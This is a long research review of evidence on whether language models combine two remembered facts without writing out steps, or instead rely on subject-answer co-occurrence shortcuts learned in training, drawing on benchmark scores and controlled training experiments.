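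A simple statistical rule gives a rough idea of the risk. If a pair appears in none of n documents drawn at random from a larger collection, we can be about 95% confident that its rate in that collection is below 3 in n, which here is 3 in 4.8 billion. A training set with twice as many documents of the same kind would on average contain the pair fewer than six times. So few occurrences probably teach a model little, unless one of them states the two-hop fact. But the estimate depends on the training documents being similar to the ones searched. If the pretraining data included a Cambodian newspaper archive, the estimate would be useless for the item about the law university, since a report on a graduation ceremony could easily mention both the university and the anthem.

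Such a report would probably be in Khmer, so a search for English names would miss it. If models can transfer an association between languages, the item would have a shortcut that the search couldn't detect. Paraphrase causes the same problem within a single language. A document may mention "the country's anthem" or "the law university in Phnom Penh" without giving the name. Alias matching helps with established alternative names but not with descriptions, because there is no complete list of them.

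Synthetic text is a more serious and growing worry, because developers now train models partly on text that other models have written. A model that writes out its reasoning can easily find the anthem that belongs to the Royal University of Law and Economics, and a later model trained on that output may learn the composed fact directly. People have little reason to write a sentence stating such a fact, but a program that generates practice questions from Wikidata might produce thousands of them. Publishing a test set adds to the problem. SOCRATES pairs each subject with its answer, so any model trained on a copy of the questions and answers has been trained on exactly the pairs that the researchers tried to exclude.

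Invented facts, like those of Balesni and colleagues, avoid all of these problems. But the models learned them in a short additional round of training, which may not resemble how they learn about universities and anthems in pretraining.

Even after a perfect search, a subject can still appear in two-step statements that don't contain the answer. For example, an article might say that the Royal University of Law and Economics is in the capital of Cambodia, which mentions the bridge entity but not the anthem. Such statements were the deciding factor in the experiments of Karmim and colleagues, and SOCRATES does not control for them. They don't give a model the co-occurrence shortcut, but because of them we can't tell from success on the set whether a model would compose facts about a subject it had seen only in single-hop statements.

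A model may also compute an answer directly even if the subject and answer never appeared together in its pretraining text. Khandelwal and Pavlick observed direct processing in some two-hop tasks and related it to the geometry of the model's representations. A question without co-occurrence therefore removes one reason a model might skip the bridge entity, but a correct answer still doesn't prove that the model used it.

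### How filtering changes the questions

The difference between a model's scores on an unfiltered set and a filtered one reflects more than the effect of shortcuts. Subjects that never appear beside a given answer tend to be subjects that rarely appear at all, so the filter keeps universities that few people write about and removes film stars. Selecting questions this way therefore introduces the same popularity confound found in the counting studies.

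Using only facts the model knows corrects for this only partly, because a model can know some facts better than others. A model could score low on SOCRATES because it knows the facts weakly, even if it composes facts well for famous subjects without relying on shortcuts.

The filter also changes the mix of relations. In Compositional Celebrities, some categories would keep nearly four fifths of their questions and at least one would keep none. If the surviving categories happen to be easier or harder to compose, the average changes for reasons unrelated to memorization. This effect can be large, because latent composability on SOCRATES depends heavily on whether the bridge entity is a country or a year.

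A fairer comparison would pair each question that passes the corpus search with one that fails it but has the same two relations and a subject that appears about equally often. The model would have to know both facts behind every question, preferably with similar confidence. If it did better on the questions whose subject and answer appear together, fame and relation type could no longer easily explain the difference. The 100,000 original candidates might supply enough matched questions for relations where some subjects appear with their answers and others don't. Questions that link a film star to her home country could not be matched this way, because the two would always appear together somewhere in the corpus.

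## How large models score when such pairs are removed

The SOCRATES researchers tested 41 language models on their filtered questions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models were current in 2024, and several generations have followed them. GPT-4o had a latent composability of 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. When GPT-4o knew both facts and had no shortcut that the researchers could find, it therefore combined the facts only about one time in thirteen. With a chain of thought, it reached 92.8%. The model evidently understood the questions and knew the facts, and nearly all of its failures came from having to combine them without writing out the steps.

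### Country bridges and year bridges

Scores differ very widely between types of question, which the averages do not show. The bridge entity is a country in questions that link a law university to an anthem, and a year in questions that link an actress to the physics prize of her birth year.

| Latent composability | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Country as bridge | 84.5% | 82.6% |
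| Year as bridge | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The overall scores are close to the year scores because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as their bridge. Only 166 have a country, and the other 91 have bridges of other kinds. Weighting GPT-4o's scores by these shares gives nearly all of its average:

0.964 × 5.7% + 0.023 × 84.5% = 5.5% + 1.9% = 7.4%

The small remainder comes from the other 91 questions and from the exclusions, which slightly change the shares for each model. About 2% of the questions therefore account for a quarter of the score. If half the questions had country bridges and half had year bridges, GPT-4o would have scored 45.1% with the same abilities. Its 7.6% score mostly reflects its results on questions with year bridges, rather than how often it composes facts in general.

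The country scores come from so few questions that they can't show which of the two models is better. Even if all 166 questions counted for a model, the sampling error on a score of 84.5% would be five or six points in either direction. The scores are still precise enough to test the strongest claim about co-occurrence, that models do not compose two facts at all unless the subject and answer appear together in the training text. If that were true, both models would have had to guess on the country questions, and the researchers had already excluded questions that a model could guess from the relation. Scores above 80% are very hard to reconcile with the claim, provided that the corpus search reliably found the subjects and answers that appear together.

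The low year scores are less informative. These models rarely composed two facts through a year when they had to answer immediately, but the test has no year questions whose subjects and answers appeared together, so it is unclear whether the models would have done better on those.

### What scale added

Larger models tended to have slightly higher latent composability, but the gain was small compared with the gain in their scores with a chain of thought. This result depends on the mix of questions. Year questions make up 96% of the set, and even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored very low on them, so the nearly flat curve for the whole set mostly reflects the results for years. Even a steep improvement on the 166 country questions would barely change the average.

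Small models have trouble with two hops even when co-occurrence can't affect the answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then tested them with prompts that contained all the necessary facts. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for someone's birth year. Most models did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Transformers with 8 billion parameters got about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. Changing the wording, answer format or subject made no real difference.

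Much larger models did better in tests by Detkov and colleagues. With their reasoning modes off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models all got 100% on two-hop questions when the prompt contained the facts under invented names. The two studies differ in more than model size, since Detkov and colleagues used finished models and *Physics of Language Models* used models fresh from pretraining on public text. Together, the two studies still make it unlikely that a model with a few billion parameters would do well on SOCRATES, whatever its training text contained.

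### How far the filter can be trusted

The country scores would mean much less if the models had seen the pairs in documents outside the proxy corpus. When the researchers also excluded questions for which Google Search found the subject and answer together, latent composability fell by an average of 3% in relative terms across five models, which would take a score of 80% to about 77.6%.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The check covers only five of the 41 models and uses so few questions that a handful could noticeably change the figure. Google also can't search a developer's licensed books or synthetic training text. Still, a few missed documents could not produce scores above 80%, because they would have to cover most of the country questions and teach the models the right answer in most of those cases.

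OLMo 7B allowed a more exact test. Its developers have published its training text, so the researchers could search every sequence the model was trained on instead of relying on a proxy corpus. A training sequence is the stretch of text that a model processes at one time, and it can contain pieces of several unrelated documents. The search therefore also finds subjects and answers that appear together by accident.

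This left 110 eligible cases, and the model succeeded on 13. In 12 of those, it began to answer the two-hop question correctly only after learning both single-hop facts.

We would expect this order if the model composed the facts, since it can't combine facts it doesn't have, whereas a direct link could in principle form before the model had learned either of them. But the order is limited evidence of composition. Single-hop facts appear in the training text far more often than the two-hop facts that follow from them, so a model would usually learn them first even if it later memorized the two-hop answer separately. The exact search is stronger evidence because it leaves no sequence from which the model could have memorized the pair, at least under the names that the search covered.

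The thirteen successes show that a model can answer some of these questions without having seen the subject and answer together, but they are too few to give a precise rate. The 12% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 19%. It isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 7.6%, because the mix of bridge types strongly affects any average. OLMo 7B failed on the other 97 questions. It is a small model by current standards, and *Physics of Language Models* suggests that models of about this size are only beginning to compose facts.

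### The threefold gap between tests

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* also compares the shortcut-free evaluation with a shortcut-prone one, in which scores were about three times as high. Because the two tests differ in three ways, the comparison does not show that two thirds of the correct answers on an ordinary two-hop test come from co-occurrence.

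First, the tests use different facts. The choice of relations for SOCRATES affects how obscure the subjects are and which bridge entities connect them to the answers. Second, only the shortcut-free test drops subject-answer pairs that a corpus search finds together. Third, only that test excludes answers that a model could guess from part of the question or gave after writing down the bridge entity.

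Only the second difference is about co-occurrence in the strict sense. The third removes relation-answer shortcuts and short chains of thought, which would raise a model's score on the other test even if its subjects and answers never appeared together in the training text. The effects also multiply, so if each of the three differences raised scores by 44%, together they would triple them, and no single difference would account for most of the increase.

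The choice of facts could produce the whole gap. GPT-4o scores 84.5% on questions with country bridges and 5.7% on those with year bridges. On a set with 22% country questions and 78% year questions, it would score about 23% without using shortcuts, which is three times its actual 7.6%. This mix is hypothetical, and the shortcut-prone test may not have it, but we can learn little from the ratio unless both tests have the same proportions of each type.

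Researchers could solve part of the problem with little extra work by applying the scoring exclusions to the answers already collected for the shortcut-prone test and seeing how much of the gap disappears. They could then compare country questions only with country questions, and year questions only with year questions. The remaining gap would still include the effect of fame, but it would be a much better estimate of what co-occurrence contributes. For now, the threefold gap is good evidence that the design of a two-hop test matters a great deal, but it is not a reliable measure of how much any one shortcut contributes.

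### Newer models

No published study appears to have applied a corpus filter like that of SOCRATES to models from 2025 or 2026. The newer scores come from tests that reduce shortcuts in other ways or don't reduce them at all.

The most useful source is Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made his questions by linking facts through numbers. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Another was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Models had to respond with only the answer.

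| Correct answers without CoT | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler is the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but processing them gives the model more computation before it responds. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, even with whichever of these aids helped it most. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

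Missing knowledge explains little of the shortfall in recent models. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing.

Greenblatt did not search any corpus for his subject-answer pairs. He tried to choose facts so unrelated that memorization would be difficult, and he varied the answers enough that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Some of his questions would still fail a corpus filter. One asks for the motto of the 35th US state. Any encyclopedia article on West Virginia will probably mention both that it was the 35th state and that its motto is "Montani semper liberi", so a model could have learned to link the two directly. The question about rubidium and the literature prize is much safer, since few documents would mention both rubidium and a French novelist.

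Co-occurrence may not explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's success, for two reasons. First, GPT-4 presumably learned from much of the same public text and could have learned many of the same links, yet it answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Second, filler tokens should not help much if a model is only recalling a stored pair, because single-hop recall is already nearly perfect without them. Neither argument is decisive. Newer models may retain more of what they read, and their training text probably includes more synthetic questions of this kind.

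Hidden reasoning could also have inflated the Gemini scores. Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning inflated the results significantly. The model's near-chance accuracy on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since it should have done well on those too if it had been writing out its steps.

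He also asked models to add two facts, such as uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The model can look up both numbers independently, so these are not two-hop questions in the sense used here. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of such sums right with filler, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% when it saw the question five times. Co-occurrence seems unlikely to help with these sums, because no text would link a particular element and mathematician to the sum of their two numbers. When the model then had to name the element with that sum as its atomic number, which makes the last step depend on the others, accuracy fell to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.3% for Opus 4.5. These models seem to retrieve two facts at once with little difficulty, but have much more trouble using one retrieved fact to find another.

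Detkov and colleagues found a similar result with open models. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models they tested scored between 37% and 64% on two-hop Wikidata questions when they had to recall both facts, and at most 12% on questions with four or more hops. The models knew every individual fact, and they scored 100% when the facts were in the prompt. This suggests that they can easily follow a chain of two facts but have trouble using the first fact to retrieve the second from memory.

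These questions exclude chains whose ends are directly linked in Wikidata, but not chains whose ends appear together in text. The ends of a longer chain probably share fewer documents, so the decline from two to four hops could partly reflect the loss of shortcuts learned from those documents. But the same models also declined when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, for which they could not have learned shortcuts. On that test, Kimi fell from 99% at three hops to 29% at six. Longer chains are therefore harder even when co-occurrence doesn't change, though co-occurrence may add to the effect on questions answered from memory.

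*Omanic* (2026) reports that even when the model had answered every single-hop question correctly, its direct answers to multi-hop questions were right only about 60% of the time. Sorting questions by single-hop errors does not remove co-occurring pairs, so some of these correct answers may come from shortcuts. The result is best read as another sign that the compositionality gap persists.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would probably score well above all of these results. In informal tests with 24 improvised multi-step questions, it did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every question and far better on many, using no reasoning tokens according to OpenAI's interface. One question required the model to identify Nikola Tesla as the namesake of Belgrade's airport, count the letters in "Tesla", and name the element with that atomic number. Astra correctly named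 boron in all 20 attempts, and Sol did so in 30% of attempts. Because the questions were new, a model is unlikely to have memorized them. Nobody searched for documents that contain both the subject and the answer, but a document that mentions Belgrade and boron would give a model no reason to prefer boron to any other element.

Press reports say that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal states through the same layers more than once. Looping could help with two-hop questions, because the model could return to a fact stored in an early layer after identifying the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that looping let a small transformer answer types of two-hop question on which the ordinary version always failed. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, warns that reporters may have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one.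 He also points out that a larger model without loops would do more computation before each token too. Astra's results therefore don't yet support any particular explanation of how it composes facts.

### Why countries might be easier than years

The SOCRATES researchers suggest that pretraining gives models more practice combining facts through countries than through years. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. News articles often move from a person or place to a country and then to its president, currency or language. Writers have much less reason to go from someone's year of birth to whoever won a prize that year.

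Controlled training experiments give the idea some indirect support. Karmim and colleagues found that composition depended on whether a person had appeared in compositional contexts, while *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that it depended on whether the second-hop fact had been trained in composed form. The second condition fits the country questions better, because an obscure law university rarely appears in two-step statements, but facts about Cambodia often appear in such statements about other people and institutions. A similar reason might explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine an invented fact with a natural one but not with another invented one.

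One of several other possible explanations is that the bridge entity becomes available early inside the model. A university's country is a basic fact about it, and the language of the university's name may hint at the country, so a model might identify the country almost as soon as it has read the name, leaving more layers for the second hop. Greenblatt avoided questions about "the 17th US president" for a related reason. The phrase introduces Andrew Johnson so often that a model can treat it almost as another name for him, which leaves little of the first hop to compute. In their readings of model internals, the researchers found the bridge entity more often for question types with higher latent composability. This explanation predicts that pattern, but more practice with countries could also have produced it.

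Another possibility is that years demand more precision. A rough idea that a university is in mainland Southeast Asia already narrows the choice to a few anthems. But placing an actress's birth around 1920 helps very little, because different people won the physics prize in 1920, 1921 and 1922. Neighboring years also appear in similar contexts, which may make them harder for a model to tell apart than two countries. No one seems to have tested this on the SOCRATES questions, although it might be easy to check by looking at the wrong answers. If imprecise years are the problem, the models should often name the winner from an adjacent year.

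Models may also recall some single-hop facts more reliably than others, such as the name of a country's anthem compared with the name of a prizewinner from a particular year. Greenblatt's results suggest that such differences matter. On a subset of two-hop questions that he expected to use more familiar facts, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31% to 52%. But Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, and the subset also had fewer types of question, so familiarity is only one possible reason for Opus 4's rise.

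Some of the country answers may also come from direct links that formed without co-occurrence. A Cambodian university and the Cambodian anthem both appear among Cambodian names and places, and a model could associate them through this shared context. A person and a prizewinner connected only by a year have no comparable context in common. If models do form such links, the country scores would overstate how often they composed two facts, even if the filter removed every co-occurring pair.

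Gemini 3 Pro's results make it unlikely that years are difficult for all language models. Nearly all of Greenblatt's questions use a number as the bridge, and many require the model to turn that number into a year before it can find a prizewinner. This is at least as demanding as going from a person to a birth year and then to a laureate, yet the model answered 46% of his two-hop questions correctly without filler. The model may have seen more such combinations in training than the models of 2024 did, learned the individual facts more reliably, or done more computation between the two hops.

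Researchers could separate these explanations by asking about the same subject with both kinds of bridge, such as the anthem of the country where a university is located and the winner of the physics prize in the year the university was founded. The subject's fame would then be the same in both questions. If the researchers also chose second-hop facts that the model recalls with equal confidence, any remaining advantage for countries would have to come from the bridge or from how the model had learned to use it. To distinguish practice from the other explanations, they could then test country facts that writers rarely mention in two-step statements, such as internet domains. If practice matters, a model should do much worse on these than on presidents and currencies, even when it knows them equally well.

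## Training models on facts kept apart

Most of the models discussed so far learned from text that the researchers testing them could not fully search. Researchers who invent the facts know exactly which entities appeared together in training. The drawback is that their models are usually small or learn the invented facts in a short round of finetuning (further training on a narrow set of examples).

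### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of three names. In their example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, from the open Llama 3 8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on questions and answers about these chains, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 chains, the training data included both the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and the two single-hop questions, so the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the single-hop questions, in separate documents, and the researchers used the two-hop questions as the test.

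The models learned the individual facts and did well on the test when they could write down the spouse's name first, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. Partial progress can go unnoticed in accuracy scores, so the researchers also checked the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. For the two open models, the loss was about the same as for randomly shuffled answers, which means they had not developed even a slight preference for the right city.

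In another version of the training text, the two facts in each chain always appeared in the same document, with the marriage first. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps.

Balesni and colleagues describe this as successful composition, but the explanation they suggest is a direct shortcut. If Showing regularly follows Russ in the training documents, the model can learn to predict Showing from Russ without using Hay. Comparing the two versions comes close to the causal test that is too expensive for large models. The names and facts are the same in both, and fame can't matter because Russ was unknown. The documents also never state the two-hop facts being tested. But the new arrangement brings together the two facts as well as the subject and the answer, and having the facts side by side might also help a model that does compose.

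The researchers also ran tests with extra text between the two facts. Details about the couple, such as their heights and their climbing trips, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed a little better than for shuffled answers. With ten other couples in the document, eleven cities follow Russ's name, so proximity is a poor guide to the right one, even though both relevant facts are stated as plainly as before. This result fits a direct link better than composition, but longer documents may also just be harder to learn from. A direct link would also fit Zhang and colleagues' argument, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, that this kind of finetuning tends to teach word associations.

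Llama 3 8B also beat chance without any finetuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with facts from ten other chains. But in *Physics of Language Models*, most models did not reliably beat guessing even with every fact in the prompt. A model does not have to recall facts that are in its prompt, so neither result shows much about the effect of co-occurrence in training.

### One invented fact and one real one

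In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. They taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked about Scala's creator or its release year. They did this with 17 sets of facts, each linking about 20 invented people to real things.

The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it answered correctly only when it knew the second fact, it composed the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it knew the second one (0.20 ÷ 0.65).

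Balesni and colleagues think a shortcut could not have produced these results. This is convincing for programming languages, since no earlier text could have linked an invented woman to Scala's creator, and a surname gives no hint about someone's favorite programming language. It is less certain for some of the other sets. In the paper's examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is one of the most common Finnish surnames. A model might associate the surname with Helsinki before any finetuning, much as it could guess the location of the University of Cambodia. Hints like this could account for some of the 20%.

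So a model can reach an answer that never appeared with the subject in training. The reason one real fact makes so much difference is harder to explain. The result surprised the researchers, and their preliminary experiments ruled out differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing as explanations. Pretraining may have already given the model practice with the real fact in two-step statements.

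### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim and colleagues controlled this kind of practice from the start of pretraining. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes (such as birthday, birth city and employer), one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two halves and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's half. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of all 100,000 people, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

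For one half, the training text also included two-hop statements, which made up 70% of each training batch. Some left out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." Others named it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." The researchers wrote both kinds as ordinary sentences or as structured data records.

They then finetuned the model on two-hop questions about three quarters of the people in this half. They tested it on questions about the remaining quarter and about the people in the other half, who had appeared only in biographies.

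| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, people in such statements | Two-hop accuracy, all other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences without the bridge | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sentences with the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Records without the bridge | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Records with the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the model answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly for both groups, so it failed on two-hop questions even though it had learned the facts. A version with the Llama 3 architecture showed the same pattern. Its best score was 0.78 for people who appeared in two-hop statements and no more than 0.02 for everyone else.

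The two-hop statements left less room for biographies, and in some versions single-hop accuracy for people who didn't appear in those statements fell to about 0.4. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the two-hop failures. When the statements left out the bridge, single-hop accuracy for these people was still 0.75. With every kind of statement, two-hop accuracy was 0.00 even when the model answered both single-hop questions correctly.

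### Whether the text contained the tested answers

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see a person in compositional contexts during pretraining before it can compose facts about that person. They describe the successes as transfer to unseen questions, but the questions were unseen only during finetuning. According to their appendix, they split the exposed half into training and test people for finetuning, while the two-hop statements in pretraining covered the whole half, including the test people. The model may well have read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" many times before being tested on where his friend was born.

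The paper doesn't state that every tested pair appeared in the pretraining text, but the amount of text suggests it. With two relations to other people and eight possible second hops, each person has 16 two-hop facts, or 800,000 for the exposed half. Adding sentences without the bridge increased the unique text from 60 million to 129.6 million tokens. The added text amounts to about 87 tokens per two-hop fact, far more than the dozen or so needed for the example sentence.

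The scores of up to 0.76 could therefore come mostly from recall. The model could have stored "birth city of Marcus Halloway's friend" as a single fact, which is the composite shortcut that Ju and colleagues described. Three-hop accuracy supports this explanation, because it stayed at chance even for people with high two-hop scores. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the two-hop statements taught the model associations for particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

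Some of their other figures support this reading but conflict with the main results. In a breakdown for the version that scored 0.76, the model named a tested person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time. A model that always went through the friend or enemy could hardly get 76% of the two-hop questions right if it could identify only 60% of these people. But the main results give an overall single-hop accuracy of 0.99 for the same version and group, which is impossible if accuracy is 0.60 on two of the eight kinds of fact. The breakdown may come from another run or group, so it is not safe to rely on it.

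Training on two-hop statements that named the bridge gave no better accuracy than training without any two-hop statements. In the example, Marcus Halloway and Ashford appear in the same short sentence, which also states the two-hop fact. Co-occurrence of subject and answer was therefore not enough to create a direct link that the model could use.

Karmim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that naming the bridge encourages direct associations, while leaving it out better matches the test, where the bridge is also missing. A closely related explanation comes from the training objective. If the text names Delia Crane before "Ashford", the model can predict the city from her name alone, because her biography gives her birthplace. A link from Marcus to Ashford would then hardly improve its predictions. If the sentence leaves her out, the model has to use Marcus's name, either by storing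 a direct link or by working out who his friend is.

This would mean that document counts like those Ju and colleagues used mix co-occurrences that help create a shortcut with ones that don't. A document could mention the subject and the answer together thousands of times without creating a shortcut if it always names the bridge just before the answer.

Balesni and colleagues' documents also named the bridge, but Llama 3 8B did better than chance. The results may differ because of how well each model had already learned the second fact. Llama was trained on the documents only once, and they were its first exposure to Hay's birthplace, so for a while Russ's name predicted the city as well as Hay's did. Karmim and colleagues' model was trained on its text hundreds of times and could also learn Delia Crane's birthplace from separate biographies. This explanation is only a guess, since the models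 also differ greatly in size and prior training.

### Which of the two facts needs practice

Other researchers have trained models on artificial facts and left the tested combinations out of the training data. Boshi Wang and colleagues provided the basic design in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They found that a small transformer could learn to answer new two-hop questions if training continued long after it had memorized its examples, a delayed improvement called grokking. It still failed on questions whose two facts it had seen only individually, not in any two-hop example.

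This work distinguishes in-distribution facts, which also form part of some two-hop training examples, from out-of-distribution facts, which appear in training only on their own. Jiaran Ye and colleagues, in *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, extended the design by making this distinction separately for each hop, which gives four types of question.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used all four types. It created 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop examples built from 95% of those facts. The last column is for the looped version, which makes two passes through its layers.

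| Facts that two-hop training examples used | Accuracy on new questions, ordinary transformer | Accuracy on new questions, looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Perfect | 1.00 |
| Only the second | Rises late in training | 0.97 |
| Only the first | Near chance | 0.97 |
| Neither | Near chance | 0.84 |

Co-occurrence can't explain the pattern in the ordinary transformer. Each entity is the subject of about 137 two-hop examples and 20 single facts, whose answers are spread at random over 2,000 entities. By a rough calculation, the correct answer would have followed the subject somewhere in training for fewer than 8% of test questions, and this share should be about the same in every row. Yet accuracy ranges from perfect to near chance, depending mainly on whether training included a two-hop example that used the second fact.

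The researchers attribute this to which layers learn to retrieve each fact. When the model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the bridge entity, and the upper layers must then retrieve a fact about it. They can do this only for facts that they were themselves trained to retrieve. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words, substantially improved performance on the questions the model had failed, even though this training included no two-hop examples.

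Balesni and colleagues had suspected that their models failed for a similar reason, namely that a model represents an entity differently when it has to produce it as an answer than when it has to look up a fact about it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports measurements consistent with this. It compares the bridge entity's internal representation during a two-hop question with its representation near the bottom of the network when it appears as a word. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003 in the ordinary transformer and 0.81 in the looped one.

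These results suggest a different interpretation of Karmim and colleagues' experiment. The people who had never appeared in two-hop statements had friends who hadn't either, so the model had no practice with either fact. It may have failed because of a fact about the friend, such as their birthplace, rather than because the subject was unfamiliar. The same is true of Russ and Hay. Hassan-Virtanen was also new, but the model could have practiced with facts about Scala during pretraining.

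A small change to Karmim and colleagues' design would test this. They could remove every two-hop statement about Marcus Halloway and keep those about other people who have Delia Crane as a friend or enemy. Marcus and Ashford would then never appear together in a two-hop statement, but the model would still train on two-hop statements involving Delia's birthplace. If it could name the birthplace of Marcus's friend, that would be much better evidence of composition than any score in the original experiment.

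### Storing each fact twice

If the upper layers need their own copy of a fact, composition should take up more of a model's memory. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much models of different sizes could learn. Earlier work had found that a transformer can store about two bits of factual information per parameter. Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to randomly chosen others. Leaving out smaller terms, the amount of information a model has to store depends on how it answers two-hop questions:

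- It stores each single-hop fact once and uses it for either hop: N × R × log₂N bits
- It stores each fact twice, once for each hop: 2 × N × R × log₂N bits
- It memorizes every two-hop answer separately: N × R² × log₂N bits

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, storing every fact once takes about 170,000 bits, storing every fact twice takes about 340,000 bits, and memorizing every two-hop answer takes about 2.9 million bits. Memorizing the answers takes more than eight times as much space as storing the facts twice, so a model with limited capacity would do better to compose answers from the facts.

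Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on such data, using up to 250,000 invented people. Without chain of thought, the results best fit the hypothesis that the models stored each fact twice. With chain of thought, the results came closer to those expected if the models stored each fact once, as predicted. The researchers don't consider this conclusive. In their single-hop tests, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of two, and the researchers' calculation depends on this capacity limit as well as the method of answering.

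Their tests on new questions support the same conclusion. The models could answer two-hop questions missing from the training data, but only if both facts had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions. When the researchers removed all two-hop questions that started with a particular fact, or all that ended with it, the models failed on those questions, although they still learned to answer the single-hop question about that fact.

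This conflicts in part with *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where practice with the second fact was eventually sufficient. Johnston and colleagues' models were much smaller, and many were close to their capacity limit, which may have left no room for the later improvement. In both studies, a model without loops failed if it had had no practice with the second fact.

Johnston and colleagues also made small models rely on shortcuts. They reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4 but kept ten two-hop questions for every single-hop question in training. Each two-hop answer then appeared 2.5 times as often as each single-hop answer. The models memorized two-hop answers until they had no capacity left, learned almost none of the single-hop facts, and failed on every kind of new question. They had enough capacity to do much better by composing, but they would first have had to lose some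 of the answers they had memorized.

Repeated two-hop facts can therefore lead a model to compose facts, as in the experiments with 17 relations, or to memorize answers, as in those with 4. Natural text probably has both effects, since it repeats a few two-hop facts about famous people very often and most others rarely or never.

### Combining facts from different sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* used a more realistic network of facts, a graph based on Wikidata with fictional names for its roughly 25,000 entities. The researchers divided the graph's 54,500 links among simulated experts, each of whom wrote paragraphs about only one cluster of facts. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 6 million of these paragraphs and on 80,000 two-hop facts that each lay within a single expert's knowledge. The main test used two-hop facts that combined the knowledge of two experts.

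The model answered 34% of these questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. Direct links learned from single-hop facts could give the right answer to at most 8.7% of the questions. Guessing a common answer of the type the second relation calls for would get about 20% right, and is presumably the source of the paper's higher baseline. Even if a model used both shortcuts perfectly and they never applied to the same question, it would reach only 28.7%. The remaining gap is modest evidence of composition, since a model could also guess better by using both relations in the question.

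The direct-connection baseline of 8.6% for questions within one expert's knowledge needs more caution, because it leaves out many pairs of entities that share a paragraph but aren't connected by a single-hop fact. For example, one paragraph gives Glimmerhold's place of death as Galadron Abyss and then names the head of government there, so the subject and answer of a two-hop question appear together, as in Balesni and colleagues' same-document experiment. This omission affects the 34% much less, because the two facts come from different experts and so from different paragraphs.

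Adding more two-hop examples steadily raised accuracy. Rewording the single-hop paragraphs raised it further, from 34% to 37%, but rewording the two-hop examples had no effect. With chain of thought, accuracy exceeded 60%.

### From invented facts to pretraining

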